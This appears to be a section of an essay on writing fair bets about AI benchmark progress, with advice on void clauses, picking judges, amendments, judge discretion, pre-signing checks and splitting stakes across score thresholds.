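Anna and Ben could pay for a test themselves, but five runs might cost $70,000, and the bet is for $600. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, and private bettors should limit the work of settling a bet almost as strictly.

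A void clause has a real chance of being used. The Manifold market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* can be cancelled if METR stops publishing a headline figure and its later tests are too different to compare. A comment on that market reports a rough poll of about a dozen METR staff, who on average gave a similar question for the end of 2026 only about a 60% chance of getting a clear answer.

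The judge should also wait until the deadline before declaring any question void. In May 2025, after OpenAI replaced its risk framework, Binksmith and colleagues announced that their questions about persuasion and about chemical, biological and nuclear threats would both resolve as ambiguous. In Epoch AI's final results, only the persuasion question is void, and the other resolved as yes.

#### Who judges?

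In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100 by the end of 2021. According to Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear as the date approached what "regularly" or even "restaurant" meant, and the bettors needed an arbiter. Choosing an arbiter so late is awkward because each side may already know which way the candidates lean. Marcus and Brundage will choose their judges by mutual agreement, but the published terms don't name any judges or cover what happens if the two can't agree.

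The terms should name more than one judge. If a judge has a 5% chance each year of dying, losing interest or falling out with one of the bettors, the chance that the judge will still be available in 2036 is only 60%. With three judges whose risks are independent, the chance that at least one will be available is 94%.

A judge should also have nothing to gain from the outcome. The AI Futures Project explains that Eli Lifland kept his name off the 2025 survey's leaderboard because he decided its results. If money is at stake, the judge should not take part in the bet at all.

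If both sides stake the same amount, they can use Long Bets to review the terms and settle disagreements. *Long Term Bets* points out that the Long Bets fee partly covers this work.

#### Conceding and amending

*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* reports that Warren Buffett's opponent conceded their ten-year bet in May 2017, with only months left. Anna or Ben may also concede early, but nothing else in the agreement should depend on a concession. Metaculus advises against questions about when a losing candidate will concede, because people under pressure choose vague words. Under Anna and Ben's terms, a concession counts only when the money arrives.

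Amendments can create new gaps. When Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task about mathematical proofs, they limited the extra reading it might require to "N [TBA] additional pages" without setting the number. A comment under their bet warns that a Manifold market on it relied on an earlier version of the terms. The terms should therefore be in one signed, dated text. The January check is there because people can discuss an unclear term more honestly before they know whom it will help.

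### How much should the judge decide?

*Systematizing Epistemics*, a LessWrong post on settling forecasts, describes two ways to write rules. The writer can put in the details at the start, or state general principles and set up a procedure for deciding the details when they come up.

Detailed terms prevent many disputes, but they can fail to capture the disagreement behind the bet. A comment on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market whose traders lost a lot of real money, and concludes that it is very hard to write precise criteria that also match the headline question. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among common failures.

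A developer might write 50,000 imitations of the puzzles in suite S and train a small program only on those. If the program got 1,800 answers right, Anna would win, even if it was useless for everything else and the argument had been about whether machines would learn to reason. Ben could ask for a judge, Chloe, to decide whether the system "really reasons", but the result would then depend on her philosophy of mind.

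Marcus and Brundage gave their judges much more discretion. The judges may consult anyone, take months, and decide how general a system is. This can be fairer than an answer key. When a reader brought up films that leave a question open, Marcus replied that he would accept "hard to say", with considerations on each side, as a great answer. But another reader objected that the terms don't address whether a system must succeed repeatedly, so one legal brief without an invented case might be a fluke. A third pointed out that 10,000 lines in one programming language can hold far more logic than 10,000 in another.

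For a bet on a test score, it makes sense to specify everything about the score in the terms and let a judge handle what nobody can foresee, such as a leak of the test or a successor to it. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions so that a "resolution council" could settle matters that explicit criteria can't easily capture.

Anna and Ben should also add a sentence stating the bet's purpose, for Chloe to use in cases the terms don't cover: "This bet is about whether AI systems will solve nearly all the puzzles in S, by whatever method." If Ben can't accept "by whatever method", he wants a different bet, and drafting this sentence lets him discover that before signing.

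### Checks before signing

Anna and Ben should try some of the items themselves, which Barnett regretted not doing with MATH. Because S is private, they would need to get the keepers' permission and promise secrecy. Even 20 items are useful. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, 20 items chosen at random will include at least one wrong answer about 88% of the time, though Anna and Ben would still have to notice it.

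Next, Chloe should decide the bet as if the deadline were today. The verdict is obvious because the best score is only 30%, but to reach it properly she has to find five official runs, a record of their cost and the results page. If she can't, the terms rely on evidence that nobody collects. She should also rule on a few invented cases that all fail under the terms, such as a total of 1,799, a run that cost $14,300, and a pass that the developer announced but the keepers never confirmed.

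Each side should then name a result that they would feel the terms had decided wrongly. Ben might name the small program trained on imitation puzzles. Anna might name a model that passes easily in 2036 at $20,000 a run and whose cost falls below the limit a few months later. They can change the terms to deal with these cases or write down that they accept them, so that neither can claim to be surprised in 2037.

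Finally, they should record their probabilities and their reasons. Long Bets requires a written argument from each side and promises to examine the arguments publicly at the end. Anna would write 90% and explain that she thinks 2026 was a normal year, while Ben would write 60% and explain that he suspects the last 80 items are of a different kind. Ben will have won for the reason he gave if the best systems reach 320 and stay there, but not if they stop at 200 because the money for computing ran out. It would also help if each stated the chance that the bet will end up void, and if either puts it at 40%, they should revisit the terms.

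### Several smaller bets

With a single threshold, $600 can depend on one item. Splitting the money between thresholds reduces that risk. Suppose Anna and Ben give these probabilities for the best official score on S:

| Threshold | Anna | Ben | Price of a $1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 items | 95% | 85% | 90 cents |
| 360 items | 90% | 60% | 75 cents |
| 380 items | 80% | 40% | 60 cents |

If Anna buys 200 tickets at each threshold, she pays $180 + $150 + $120 = $450 and Ben puts in $150, as before, but the outcomes are different.

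| Best official score | Anna's result with one bet at 360 | Anna's result with three bets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 320 | −$450 | −$450 |
| 320 to just under 360 | −$450 | −$250 |
| 360 to just under 380 | +$150 | −$50 |
| 380 or more | +$150 | +$150 |

If one evaluator recorded 340 correct answers and another recorded 370, the dispute would be worth $600 with the single bet and $200 with the three bets. This protection only slightly reduces each side's expected gain, from $90 to $80 by its own probabilities.

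The separate prices also show that the two disagree mostly about the hardest items, since they are only 10 points apart on whether systems will reach 320 but 40 points apart on 380.

Forecasters have also used the same list of tasks with other thresholds. One reader offered to join Marcus's side of the bet with Brundage at six or seven tasks out of ten instead of eight. In the prediction that Taylor checked, Marcus set the threshold at four.

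Smaller bets can also cover different interpretations. Metaculus suggests replacing a broad question that fails the clairvoyance test, such as whether the United States will decline as a world power, with several specific ones. Anna and Ben could put a third of the money on the strict terms above, a third on a pass at any cost, and a third on whether Chloe thinks in 2036 that AI systems reason as well as she does. At least one of the bets should be on a different test, because every bet that depends on S's scores could become void if the keepers of S close down.
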